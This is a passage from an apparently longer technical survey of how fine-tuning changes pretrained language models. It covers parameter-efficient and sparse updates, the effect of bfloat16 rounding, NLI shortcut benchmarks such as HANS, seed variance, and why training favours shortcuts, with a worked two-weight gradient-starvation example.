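Styles that needed fewer parameters also gave better results on GSM8K and five harder variants of it, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The correlation was 0.82 for the text's per-token predictability under the original model and 0.31 for its length. Some of the 0.93 comes from the method itself, because a style that even a large addition struggles to fit will need more parameters to reach the common threshold and will probably also do badly on the test. Prasad and colleagues report that the result holds over a wide range of thresholds, which makes it less likely to depend on one convenient choice of threshold.

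These counts are in the millions partly because the smallest addition tested was already a rank-1 change to two matrices in every layer, so they are not comparable with the 207 for RoBERTa. The more informative comparison is within the table, where a few sentences of reasoning reduced the number of parameters by a factor of more than a thousand on the same problems. This is likely because a model that writes only the answer must complete the whole calculation before its first word, while written steps divide the calculation into parts that the pretrained model can nearly do already. Intrinsic dimension thus measures how far a model is from producing a certain kind of output, and the same skill can have very different values depending on the form of the output.

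### How much a short change can hold

A fine-tuning update can be too small to contain the skill it produces. The 774 numbers trained to make RoBERTa-large recognise matching questions hold at most about 25,000 bits, at 32 bits each. That is too few to store even a tenth of QQP's 364,000 training labels, so the model must have worked out most of its answers using what it learned in pretraining. The thirteen 16-bit numbers trained for word problems hold only 208 bits (26 bytes), too few to spell out a method for solving them. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for example towards longer solutions.

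The argument is weaker for some other results. At 32 bits each, the 207 numbers for MRPC could hold about 6,600 bits, more than enough to store its 3,700 yes-or-no labels. BERT's biases could hold about 3 million bits, and MNLI's labels contain at most about 620,000. As with the grafting masks, the size of these changes does not by itself rule out that the models learned something substantial.

Success from training only a few parameters does not show that the pretrained model could already perform the task. With BERT-base frozen, a new classifier reached only 42.4% accuracy on MNLI, where guessing gives about 33%. Pretraining had apparently supplied most of what inference on MNLI requires, but in a form that a linear classifier could not read from the vector it was given. A small change to the model's biases was enough to make the answer readable from that vector.

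These results don't show where ordinary fine-tuning makes its changes, because training succeeds under many different restrictions. BERT can learn MNLI through its biases alone or its top layers alone, and RoBERTa can learn paraphrase through random combinations of all its parameters. Aghajanyan and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gap between training and test error that grows with √(d/m), where m is the number of training examples. The bound applies only to models trained within the random subspace, and they note that research had not yet shown that ordinary training stays within such a space.

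### Sparse changes and rounding

Reinforcement learning can leave most parameters unchanged even when all of them are trainable. In most of the released models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared, it changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters. These were spread across the layers, with a similar share in almost every weight matrix, and only the normalisation parameters hardly changed. In the four models whose updates they tested for rank, the updates had on average more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, so they were sparse but not low-rank.

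Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training with all the other parameters frozen. In two experiments, this reproduced 94.0% and 90.5% of the original run's final weights, and the models did at least as well as the originals on every test. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning concentrates its changes in a small subnetwork, and attributed this mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write.

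Later work attributes much of the sparsity to rounding. Researchers usually store and run these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only about two to three significant decimal digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that a weight w keeps its stored value unless it changes by roughly |w|/256. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, the optimiser Adam moves a weight by around 0.000003 per step, so it would take about 26 steps in the same direction to change the stored value. The training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy in which these steps add up, but for many weights the total never reaches the threshold.

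If this explanation is right, the parameters that look unchanged should have changed in the 32-bit copy, and they did. Miahi and Belilovsky found non-zero gradients for about 99% of parameters, while about 99% of the 16-bit values stayed the same from one step to the next. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that an update to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model left only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights unchanged, but 99.93% appeared unchanged when rounded to 8 bits. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their reinforcement learning entirely in 32-bit numbers, the sparsity vanished and performance stayed the same.

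The share of parameters that appear unchanged also depends on how they are counted. Mukherjee and colleagues treated any difference below 0.00001 as no change. In an appendix, they report that a much stricter tolerance reduced one model's unchanged share from 81% to 52%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a test suited to the 16-bit format and found that 36% to 92% of parameters were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised training. The gap between the two methods is therefore real in the stored models, but part of it probably reflects the learning rate. Reinforcement learning becomes unstable at high learning rates, so it usually uses lower ones than supervised training. When Zhu and colleagues raised the rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

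The sparse difference between the stored model and the original is real, because the stored model computes with the unchanged values. But rounding can produce such a difference even if training did not select a subnetwork to hold the skill.

Zhu and colleagues argue that training itself favors certain weights and that rounding only exaggerates this. They compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. For each pair of models, they measured the weights that changed in both as a share of those that changed in either. In the attention queries of one layer, this share averaged 58%, compared with 43% expected by chance. Small weights changed more often than others, which is consistent with rounding because a smaller update is enough to change them. Weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest operations changed less often, but these also tend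 to be large, so rounding could also explain this.

In another experiment, the researchers rotated the weights within a layer so that the model computed the same function with different individual values. The overlap between runs then fell to chance in that layer and stayed high in the others. This shows that the pattern depends on the pretrained weights and not just on the training data. However, the rotation also changes which weights are small, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of the preference from the effect of rounding.

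The high rank of the changes is also a poor guide to what the skill requires. Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank changes after every training method they tried, including supervised ones. Rank includes every independent component, however small, so rounding each entry separately can turn a rank-1 change into a high-rank one. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that rank-1 additions can match full training in reinforcement learning, so a full-rank change may contain far more than the task needs.

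## Testing fine-tuned models for shortcuts

Most experiments on pruning, grafting and low-rank training measure a skill by accuracy on examples from the same source as the training data, where a shortcut often gives the right answer. To determine which rule a model has learned, researchers withhold part of the input, build examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, retrain the model with other random seeds, or edit one feature of an ordinary example.

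### Predicting the label from one sentence

An NLI label describes the relation between two sentences, so a classifier that reads only the hypothesis should do no better than always choosing the most common label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a simple classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested a recurrent network on ten datasets. Both classifiers did far better than the most-common-label baseline on MNLI and on SNLI, an older dataset built from photo captions.

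| Dataset | Most common label | Word-based classifier | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, genres in the training data | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The clues come from the habits of the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses. To find them, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

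PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) ]

Suppose contradictions make up a third of all hypotheses but two-thirds of those that contain "nobody". The ratio inside the logarithm is then 2, and it would be 1 for a word unrelated to the label. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were overrepresented in contradictions, because negating a sentence is a quick way to contradict it. General words like "animal", "outdoors" and "some" were overrepresented in entailed hypotheses, as were "because" and added details such as "tall" or "popular" in neutral ones. In SNLI, "sleeping" was a sign of contradiction, since it conflicts with almost any activity in a photo. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, because their worked example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors".

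The classifiers must combine many weak clues to get this result, because each of the five words most typical of contradiction in MNLI appears in at most 7.6% of the contradictory hypotheses. Hypothesis length is another clue. In SNLI, about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed.

Poliak and colleagues' network beat the most common label on six of the ten datasets. The gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to fit a given label. But the network also scored 86.6% on a dataset that other researchers had converted automatically from semantic-role annotations, above the best published result for a model that saw both sentences (80.6%). *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on data written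 by language models instead of crowdworkers, and that a classifier trained on one model's hypotheses works better on another model's than on SNLI.

These results show that the data contains a shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues also argued that NLI models rely on it heavily. They called a test example "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" if it did not, then retested three leading models of the time. The best scored 87.6% on MNLI's easy examples and 64.1% on the hard ones. However, the hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard examples by definition. A model that used only the same clues would also score close to zero, so a model that scored 64.1% was getting a good deal of information from the premise. The hard examples may also be harder for reasons unrelated to these clues.

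Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare training a model to training a person. A person who sees only hypotheses has to learn the give-away words, while one who also sees the premises may learn to do the task properly. To find out which had happened in RoBERTa-base, they chose SNLI examples that a simple model could solve from surface clues, kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. One hypothesis says that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. It contradicts the original premise, in which she is walking the ox in a lush green field, but is entailed by the new one, in which the ox carries her through the Sahara.

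RoBERTa gave the new label for 73% of the 300 rewritten pairs on average, so it usually followed the premise even when the hypothesis contained clues to the old label. It was right only 42% of the time on the 50 pairs that changed from neutral to entailment. The standard error is about 7 points, but this is far enough below the accuracy for the other label changes (76% to 90%) to suggest that the clues still had some influence. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later covered more tasks and datasets, and found that models trained on full inputs sometimes rely on one part of them, depending on the task and the data.

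### Three heuristics and 30,000 sentence pairs

A more direct test uses examples on which the suspected shortcut always gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues built such a test, called HANS, for three rules that a model could learn from MNLI. Each rule is a special case of the one before it. For each rule, the table gives a sentence pair on which it fails and the accuracy of a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI.

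| Rule: the premise entails any hypothesis that is... | Premise and hypothesis for which the rule fails | BERT, rule gives the right answer | BERT, rule gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| made up of its words (lexical overlap) | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken sequence of its words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
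| a complete grammatical unit within it (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

HANS has 30 templates, ten for each rule, with 1,000 sentence pairs per template. Each rule gives the right answer for half of its templates. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a model cannot reject "The lawyer visited the doctors" as an unlikely event. They used only verbs that appear in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MNLI. HANS does not distinguish contradiction from neutral, so either answer counts as "not entailed".

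A model that guessed because these sentences were too hard would score about 50% in both columns. BERT scored far below that on the pairs where the rules fail, because it labelled nearly everything "entailment". Crowdworkers who passed some simple checks did about equally well on both kinds of pair, with 75% correct on the entailed pairs and 77% on the others. Three linguists averaged 97%.

BERT did not always apply the rules. It correctly rejected about half of the hypotheses taken from a clause introduced by a word like "if" or "unless", and 39% of those that split up a phrase like "the actor and the doctor". But it scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object. Recognising a swap requires only telling the subject from the object, and Merchant and colleagues, using probes, still found this kind of grammatical information in BERT after fine-tuning on MNLI.

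### Balancing the clues in an argument task

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) uses a task whose design makes it possible to cancel out the clues. A model receives a claim, a reason and two warrants, which are assumptions that connect the reason to a conclusion. It must choose the one that makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the alternative is that they all do.

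The best of 20 runs of BERT-large reached 77% accuracy. Guessing gives 50%, and people without training average 80%. When the researchers trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claims or reasons, its best run still reached 71%.

The strongest clue Niven and Kao found was the word "not". In 66% of the training examples, only one of the two warrants contains it, and that warrant is correct 65% of the time. In the test set, the warrant with "not" is correct only 52% of the time. A model that chose this warrant whenever only one had the word (77% of the test examples) and guessed on the rest would score about 51.5%. This clue therefore explains almost none of BERT's 71%, and BERT must have combined many others. Niven and Kao found some of these, including "is", "do" and "are", and noticed that BERT depended less on "not" than simpler models did.

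They argue that surface clues account for the whole 77%, because adding the reason to the warrants raised the best score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two. This calculation is weak because it compares only the luckiest of 20 runs for each input. The median score fell from 67.5% with the warrants alone to 57.4% when they added the reason and 50.3% when they added the claim.

Niven and Kao's balanced test is more convincing. They negated the claim in each example, which makes the other warrant correct, and tested BERT on both versions. The two versions contain the same reason and the same warrants, so a model that ignores the claim gets exactly one of them right. BERT's best run fell to 53% and its median to about 50%. A model that understood the arguments but overlooked the negation would fail in the same way. However, the original data already contained most of the negated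 claims, so BERT should have been able to process them. Niven and Kao conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The training set had only 1,210 examples, so their conclusion doesn't cover what BERT could learn from a larger one.

### The same training, different rules

The HANS results for BERT came from a single fine-tuned model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the new classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI examples, and any two models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. But the models differed greatly on the HANS pairs for which the rules fail.

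| Pairs for which the rule gives the wrong answer | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: all | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" / "The artists saw the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| – "The doctors saw the athlete and the judge" / "The athlete saw the judge" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| – "The student was stopped by the doctor" / "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 1% | 4% |
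| Subsequence: all | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Constituent: all | 3% | 13% | 24% |

With 1,000 pairs per template, the standard error of each score is at most 1.6 points, so the models did learn different things. The 0% on swapped subjects and objects in the first HANS experiment was near the bottom of the range for BERT, and even the best score, 66%, is only moderately better than guessing. But all 100 models failed on the passive sentences and did badly on subsequences.

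McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that the training loss has many minima that are equally good for MNLI, and that chance decides which one a run reaches. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for such minima using the same 100 models. They took pairs of models with parameters θ_A and θ_B and mixed them:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from one model to the other. If both models have a loss of 0.5 on MNLI and the mixture halfway between them has a loss of 0.7, there is a barrier of 0.2. If no mixture has a higher loss than the two models, they lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. To account for smaller rises in loss, Juneja and colleagues defined the distance between two models as the highest barrier on any section of the line.

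The five models that did best on HANS's lexical-overlap pairs had low barriers between them, as did the five that did worst, but barriers between models from different groups were high. When the researchers sorted all 100 models into two clusters by these barriers, a model's cluster was a good predictor of its score on those pairs. They measured the barriers on ordinary MNLI examples, so the clustering detected a difference in strategy without any HANS data.

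Models in the better cluster also relied on a shortcut. They were more sensitive to grammatical structure, but they tended to do worse on the constituent pairs, where the hypothesis is a complete clause taken from the premise but does not follow from it. Models in the other cluster behaved more as if word order did not matter. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the splits by basin and by HANS score as essentially equivalent, a stronger claim than the original finding. Juneja and colleagues report a gradual relationship, in which models near the edge of the better cluster behave a little more like those in the other one. The clusters also differed somewhat in their ordinary MNLI scores.

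They found similar clusters among models fine-tuned on QQP, the task of matching questions. As training went on, models near the boundary sometimes moved into the better cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further in. Longer training would therefore not fix every model that had started to rely on a shortcut.

A basin is a region in the space of all 110 million parameter values, so two models in different basins might differ slightly everywhere rather than use different layers or heads. But the result means that two BERTs with the same MNLI score may be following different rules, so a map of where a skill resides in one may not apply to the other. Differences in strategy could partly explain why Prasanna and colleagues found that different heads survived pruning with each seed.

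### Missing examples or a shortcut?

A model might fail on HANS only because MNLI contains too few sentences like those in HANS. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) proposes a way to check. Researchers train the model a little further on some examples from a challenge set such as HANS, then test it on both the challenge set and the original test set. If it now does well on both, the original training data lacked variety. If it still fails the challenge set, the model itself has a weakness. If its original score drops, the two datasets conflict in some way.

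By this standard MNLI is at fault, since BERT scored close to 100% on HANS after training on MNLI together with pairs like those in HANS, and its MNLI score did not suffer. This shows that BERT can learn to handle such pairs, but a BERT trained on MNLI alone still relies on the shortcut, labeling almost any hypothesis made of the premise's words as entailed. A lack of counterexamples is also one of the main reasons a model would learn a shortcut, so the two explanations are compatible.

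MNLI does contain some of the relevant evidence. The 100 BERTs trained on the same examples, yet some rejected two-thirds of the swapped sentences and others rejected none. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that fine-tuning BERT on MNLI for more than ten passes, instead of the usual three, significantly improves its HANS score. Longer training adds no new sentences, so it probably gives the model more chances to learn from the few counterexamples in MNLI. This is compatible with the trapped models that Juneja and colleagues saw, because the average can improve even if some runs do not.

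A more serious alternative is that BERT has no rule about shared words and tends to answer "entailment" when a sentence is strange. HANS cannot rule this out, because its sentences are unusual (one reads "The senators paid in the office danced") and every hypothesis is made up of the premise's words. Ordinary text provides some evidence against this alternative, since all 100 BERTs mislabelled certain MNLI pairs in which the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words. A proper test would change the overlap in ordinary examples and check whether the prediction changes.

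### Editing out a suspected cue

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated this kind of test. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any input. One pattern might be "the hypothesis contains a negation". The system runs the programs on the training data and keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.

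An association in the data does not mean that the classifier uses the pattern, as the hypothesis-only results had already shown. The system therefore checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but that label is wrong. For patterns that pass, a language model makes a small edit to each example that removes the pattern and keeps the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The effect of an edit is

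Δp = p(label | edited example) − p(label | original example)

where the label is the one associated with the pattern. If the probability falls by more than about three percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, Ravuru and Srivastava count the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

On MNLI, the system selected ten patterns without being told what to look for. They included three forms of word overlap associated with entailment, negation in the hypothesis associated with contradiction, and a pattern in hypothesis length associated with the neutral label. BERT-base relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa-base on six, and these results were the same across three random seeds. The three patterns that only BERT used were all associated with contradiction. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the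 hypothesis, although its presence made the odds of contradiction ten times as high. The strength of a correlation in the training data is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will use it.

These are edits to ordinary MNLI examples, so strange sentences cannot explain the effect of word overlap. But an edit may change more than the intended pattern. The system removed all the suspected patterns in an example together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. In an audit of 100 edits, six had changed the correct label. If each of those lowered the probability by 50 points, they alone would lower the average by three points. RoBERTa barely responded to three of the patterns, which suggests that faulty edits usually had a smaller effect, but the evidence for a pattern that only just passed the threshold would still be doubtful.

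As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava tested their method on film-review sentiment, where the words most associated with a label, such as "wonderful", express the sentiment itself. They could test five patterns on SST-2 and eight on another set of reviews, and none counted as a shortcut. They think this suggests that the method can tell shortcuts from legitimate evidence. However, the result is partly due to the procedure. An edit that removes "wonderful" but keeps the review positive has to leave or add other positive words, so the prediction should hardly change even if the classifier had been using "wonderful".

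### RoBERTa and larger language models

In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, RoBERTa, which differs from BERT mainly in its pretraining, scored 74.5% overall on HANS, and BERT scored about 52%. Always answering "entailment" gives 50%, so RoBERTa learned considerably more than the shortcut.

Better pretraining did not help with every shortcut. In the same study, researchers fine-tuned both models to recognise toxic comments, using training data in which words for religious, racial and other groups are associated with toxicity. Both models relied on the patterns the researchers found, most of which involved such words. For each of eight groups, the researchers measured accuracy separately on the toxic and non-toxic comments that mentioned it. The lowest of BERT's 16 scores was 59.0%, although its overall accuracy was 92.6%. RoBERTa's lowest score was slightly worse, at 55.7%.

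Models much larger than BERT still have trouble with HANS after fine-tuning. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI with low-rank additions in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. The BERT row below averages the three HANS categories over the 100 runs.

| Model | HANS pairs labelled "entailment" | HANS pairs labelled "not entailed" |
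|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 100 runs | 98% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.2% | 45.1% |

The two larger models scored 92% to 93% on MNLI. They rely on the shortcut much less than BERT does, but they still label more than half of the unentailed hypotheses as entailed. Their overall HANS scores, 69.6% and 72.2%, are slightly below that of RoBERTa-base, which is more than 50 times smaller. Size may still help, because RoBERTa was trained on all of MNLI and could change all its parameters, while the larger models were trained on a small sample. That sample contains even fewer counterexamples than the 261 in the full set, which may have made the shortcut harder to avoid.

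Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama model to choose among five diagnoses for a written medical case. Some training cases included someone's early, unsupported suggestion of a diagnosis, which was right 70% of the time. On new cases without a suggestion, the model chose the correct diagnosis 65.8% of the time. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion to the same cases, its accuracy fell to 37.0%. Fine-tuning may not have caused the whole drop, because the original model may already have tended to accept suggestions. Testing the original model on the same cases, with and without the wrong suggestion, would show how much of the drop came from fine-tuning.

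## Planting shortcuts and explaining why training picks them

Challenge sets like HANS can show that BERT relies on word overlap, but not why it learned that rule instead of the task. In MNLI, the crowdworkers' habits determined which shortcuts the data contains, how reliable they are and how many examples contradict them. Researchers who write their own training data can change one of these factors and keep the rest constant.

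### Two features that both fit the labels

BERT relied on word overlap even though probes could recover the relevant grammar from its representations. To explain this, *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposed that whether a fine-tuned model uses a shortcut or the core feature depends on how easily it can extract each one after pretraining, and on how many training examples contain the shortcut without the core feature.

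They tested this on grammaticality. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is grammatical because the verb agrees with "teachers". In one dataset, every grammatical sentence had a singular noun just before the verb (here "lawyer"), so a model could use that noun as a shortcut. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" is a counterexample, since it has the singular noun but is ungrammatical. Other datasets used sentence length, tense or particular words as the shortcut, for a total of 20 pairs of features. Each training set began with 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither. The researchers then added counterexamples at rates from 0% to 50%.

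To measure extractability, they trained a classifier to detect one feature and calculated the minimum description length (MDL). The classifier trains on successively larger portions of the data, and each time it predicts the labels of the next portion. The MDL is the total cost of those predictions in bits:

MDL = Σ −log₂ p(correct label)

A label predicted with probability 0.5 takes one bit to encode, and one predicted with probability 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits. A feature that the classifier learns quickly therefore has a low minimum description length (MDL). The core feature's relative extractability is the shortcut's MDL divided by the core feature's MDL.

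For each pair of features, Lovering and colleagues recorded the lowest rate of counterexamples at which the fine-tuned model reached an F1 above 0.99. The easier the core feature was to extract, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 (an encoder-decoder model) and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models learned to use it even if no training example separated the two.

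A small recurrent network trained on sequences of ten numbers showed the same pattern. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, the network made no errors once counterexamples made up 0.1% of its training data. But when the core feature was that the first and last numbers matched, it kept making errors even with a large share of counterexamples.

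The correlations are weaker evidence about the pretrained representations than they seem, because Lovering and colleagues were using one fine-tuning run to predict another. Unlike in ordinary probing, they let all the parameters change while measuring MDL. In the English experiments, they also measured the core feature by training a model to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the shortcut, which is much the same distinction the fine-tuned model later has to make. They note that they have not shown extractability to be the cause, and suggest first training a model on a task that makes the core feature easier to extract, then checking whether it needs fewer counterexamples.

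### More pretraining, fewer counterexamples

Pretraining may teach a model to detect grammatical features without making it likely to use them. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested detection and use separately in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They paired four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 tasks. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a", while sentences labelled 0 had neither. After fine-tuning, the models received new sentences that had only one of the two features. A model scored 1 if it always followed the linguistic feature and −1 if it always followed the surface one.

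Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion. When a task involved only one feature, most models learned it almost perfectly, although those trained on less than 100 million words did badly on two of the linguistic features. When a surface feature and a linguistic feature both fitted the labels, the models trained on up to a billion words mostly relied on the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base consistently tended to use the linguistic features, though it still often relied on the surface one.

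The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with sentences that contradicted the surface feature.

| Words in pretraining | Counterexamples needed before the linguistic feature began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | the switch was incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | already partway there with none |

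On a task that paired irregular past-tense verbs with capitalised titles, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples among 10,000 sentences, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The choice of surface feature also mattered, as the models seldom used sentence length but strongly favoured capitalisation.

These results fit Lovering and colleagues' account. A model that scores almost perfectly on a single feature may still learn it less easily than it learns to spot the word "the", and more pretraining may narrow that gap. The comparison between 1 billion and 30 billion words is less clean than the others because RoBERTa-base is a single model and its pretraining included news and web pages as well as books and Wikipedia.

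### A few hundred exceptions in MNLI

Natural datasets also contain counterexamples. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted 727 MNLI pairs, about 0.2% of the training set, in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably because they matched words differently. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues also found 247 pairs of questions in QQP that are made of the same words but have different meanings.

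They fine-tuned five models for up to 20 passes through the data. They used HANS to test the models trained on MNLI. For those trained on QQP, they used PAWS, a set of question pairs in which swapping words often changes the meaning.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random starting weights | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
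| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

To test whether the pretrained models' HANS scores depended on the exceptions, Tu and colleagues ranked the MNLI pairs without entailment by word overlap and removed those with the most overlap first. HANS accuracy fell as they removed more. With 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models did no better than guessing, whereas removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect. Pretraining evidently helps a model learn from rare exceptions, but the training data must still contain them. If the 6.4% is a share of the whole training set, it comes to about 25,000 pairs, so most of the removed pairs had high but not complete overlap. The experiment therefore does not show that the 727 pairs alone were responsible for the HANS scores.

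PAWS shows that some exceptions are harder to learn from than others. Models trained directly on about 12,000 examples from each test set quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS, and are grammatically more complex. The 247 exceptions in QQP may have been too few to learn from.

The exceptions also took longer to learn. BERT-base's accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples levelled off after about three passes, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on pairs with high overlap and no entailment took more than 15 passes to approach zero. Training that stops when ordinary MNLI accuracy levels off will therefore end before the model has learned much from the exceptions.

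### Shortcut questions come first

Lai, Zhang and colleagues compared how quickly a reading comprehension model learns a shortcut and the skill it replaces (*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, 2021). They made a challenging version and a shortcut version of several thousand SQuAD questions. For example, one question asks when Luther graduated. In the challenging version, the passage gives both the year he entered university and the year he received his master's degree, so the model has to connect "graduate" with "received his master's degree". The shortcut version leaves out the first date, so the model can answer by finding the only date in the passage.

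BERT reached an F1 of 90% after 250 training steps on the shortcut questions and 350 on the challenging ones. Lai and colleagues also hid some of the 768 numbers in BERT's last layer from the part that marks the answer. To reach an F1 of 91%, BERT needed 96 of these numbers visible for the shortcut questions and 384 for the challenging ones. These results come from training BERT separately on each kind of question, so they show which kind is easier to learn, but not directly what happens when a model trains on both.

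Lai and colleagues trained models on shortcut and challenging questions mixed in different proportions. BiDAF, an older model that does not use BERT's pretraining, had an F1 of 69% on challenging questions when trained only on those, and 55% when 90% of its training questions had shortcuts. BERT showed the same trend with higher scores. The researchers conclude that shortcut questions interfere with learning the harder skill. But the training set stayed the same size, so a model trained on 90% shortcut questions also saw only about 630 challenging ones instead of 6,306. Training a model on those 630 alone would show how much of the drop came from having fewer challenging questions.

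### Gradient starvation with two weights

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions of the input before complex ones, a pattern called simplicity bias. This can explain why a model learns a shortcut first, but not why it then fails to learn the core feature when that feature predicts the label better. One proposed reason is gradient starvation, in which the shortcut makes the model confident and the loss gradient becomes too small for the model to learn much more. A model with two weights is enough to show how this works.

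Let the label y be +1 or −1. The core feature is always right and has size 1, so its value is y. The shortcut has size 3 and is right 95% of the time, so its value is 3y on most examples and −3y on the rest. Its greater size stands for being easier to extract. Logistic regression gives the correct label the probability σ(m), where

m = y (w_core x_core + w_short x_short)

and σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ). The loss is −log σ(m), averaged over the examples. With a step size of 1, each step of gradient descent adds to a feature's weight w the average of

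(1 − σ(m)) y x

where x is that feature's value. The factor 1 − σ(m) is the probability the model still gives to the wrong label.

Both weights start at zero, so this probability is 0.5 for every example. The core feature's gradient is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the shortcut's is 0.5 × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35. After one step, the weights are 0.5 and 1.35. The shortcut then contributes 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 to the score m, in the wrong direction for the exceptions.

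| Examples | Share | Score m | Probability of wrong label | Contribution to core feature's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut right | 95% | 0.5 + 4.05 = 4.55 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Shortcut wrong | 5% | 0.5 − 4.05 = −3.55 | 0.972 | 0.049 |

The core feature's gradient has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.059. About five-sixths of that comes from the 5% of examples on which the shortcut fails. The other 95% are equally informative about the core feature, but they add little to its gradient because the model already gets them right with near certainty.

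If the shortcut has no exceptions, its first gradient is 1.5 and every score rises to 5. The core feature's gradient then falls to about 0.007. Its weight keeps growing very slowly, but the shortcut's weight is always three times as large. The shortcut's value is also three times as large, so it contributes nine times as much to the score. The model will misclassify any later exception, however long it trains.

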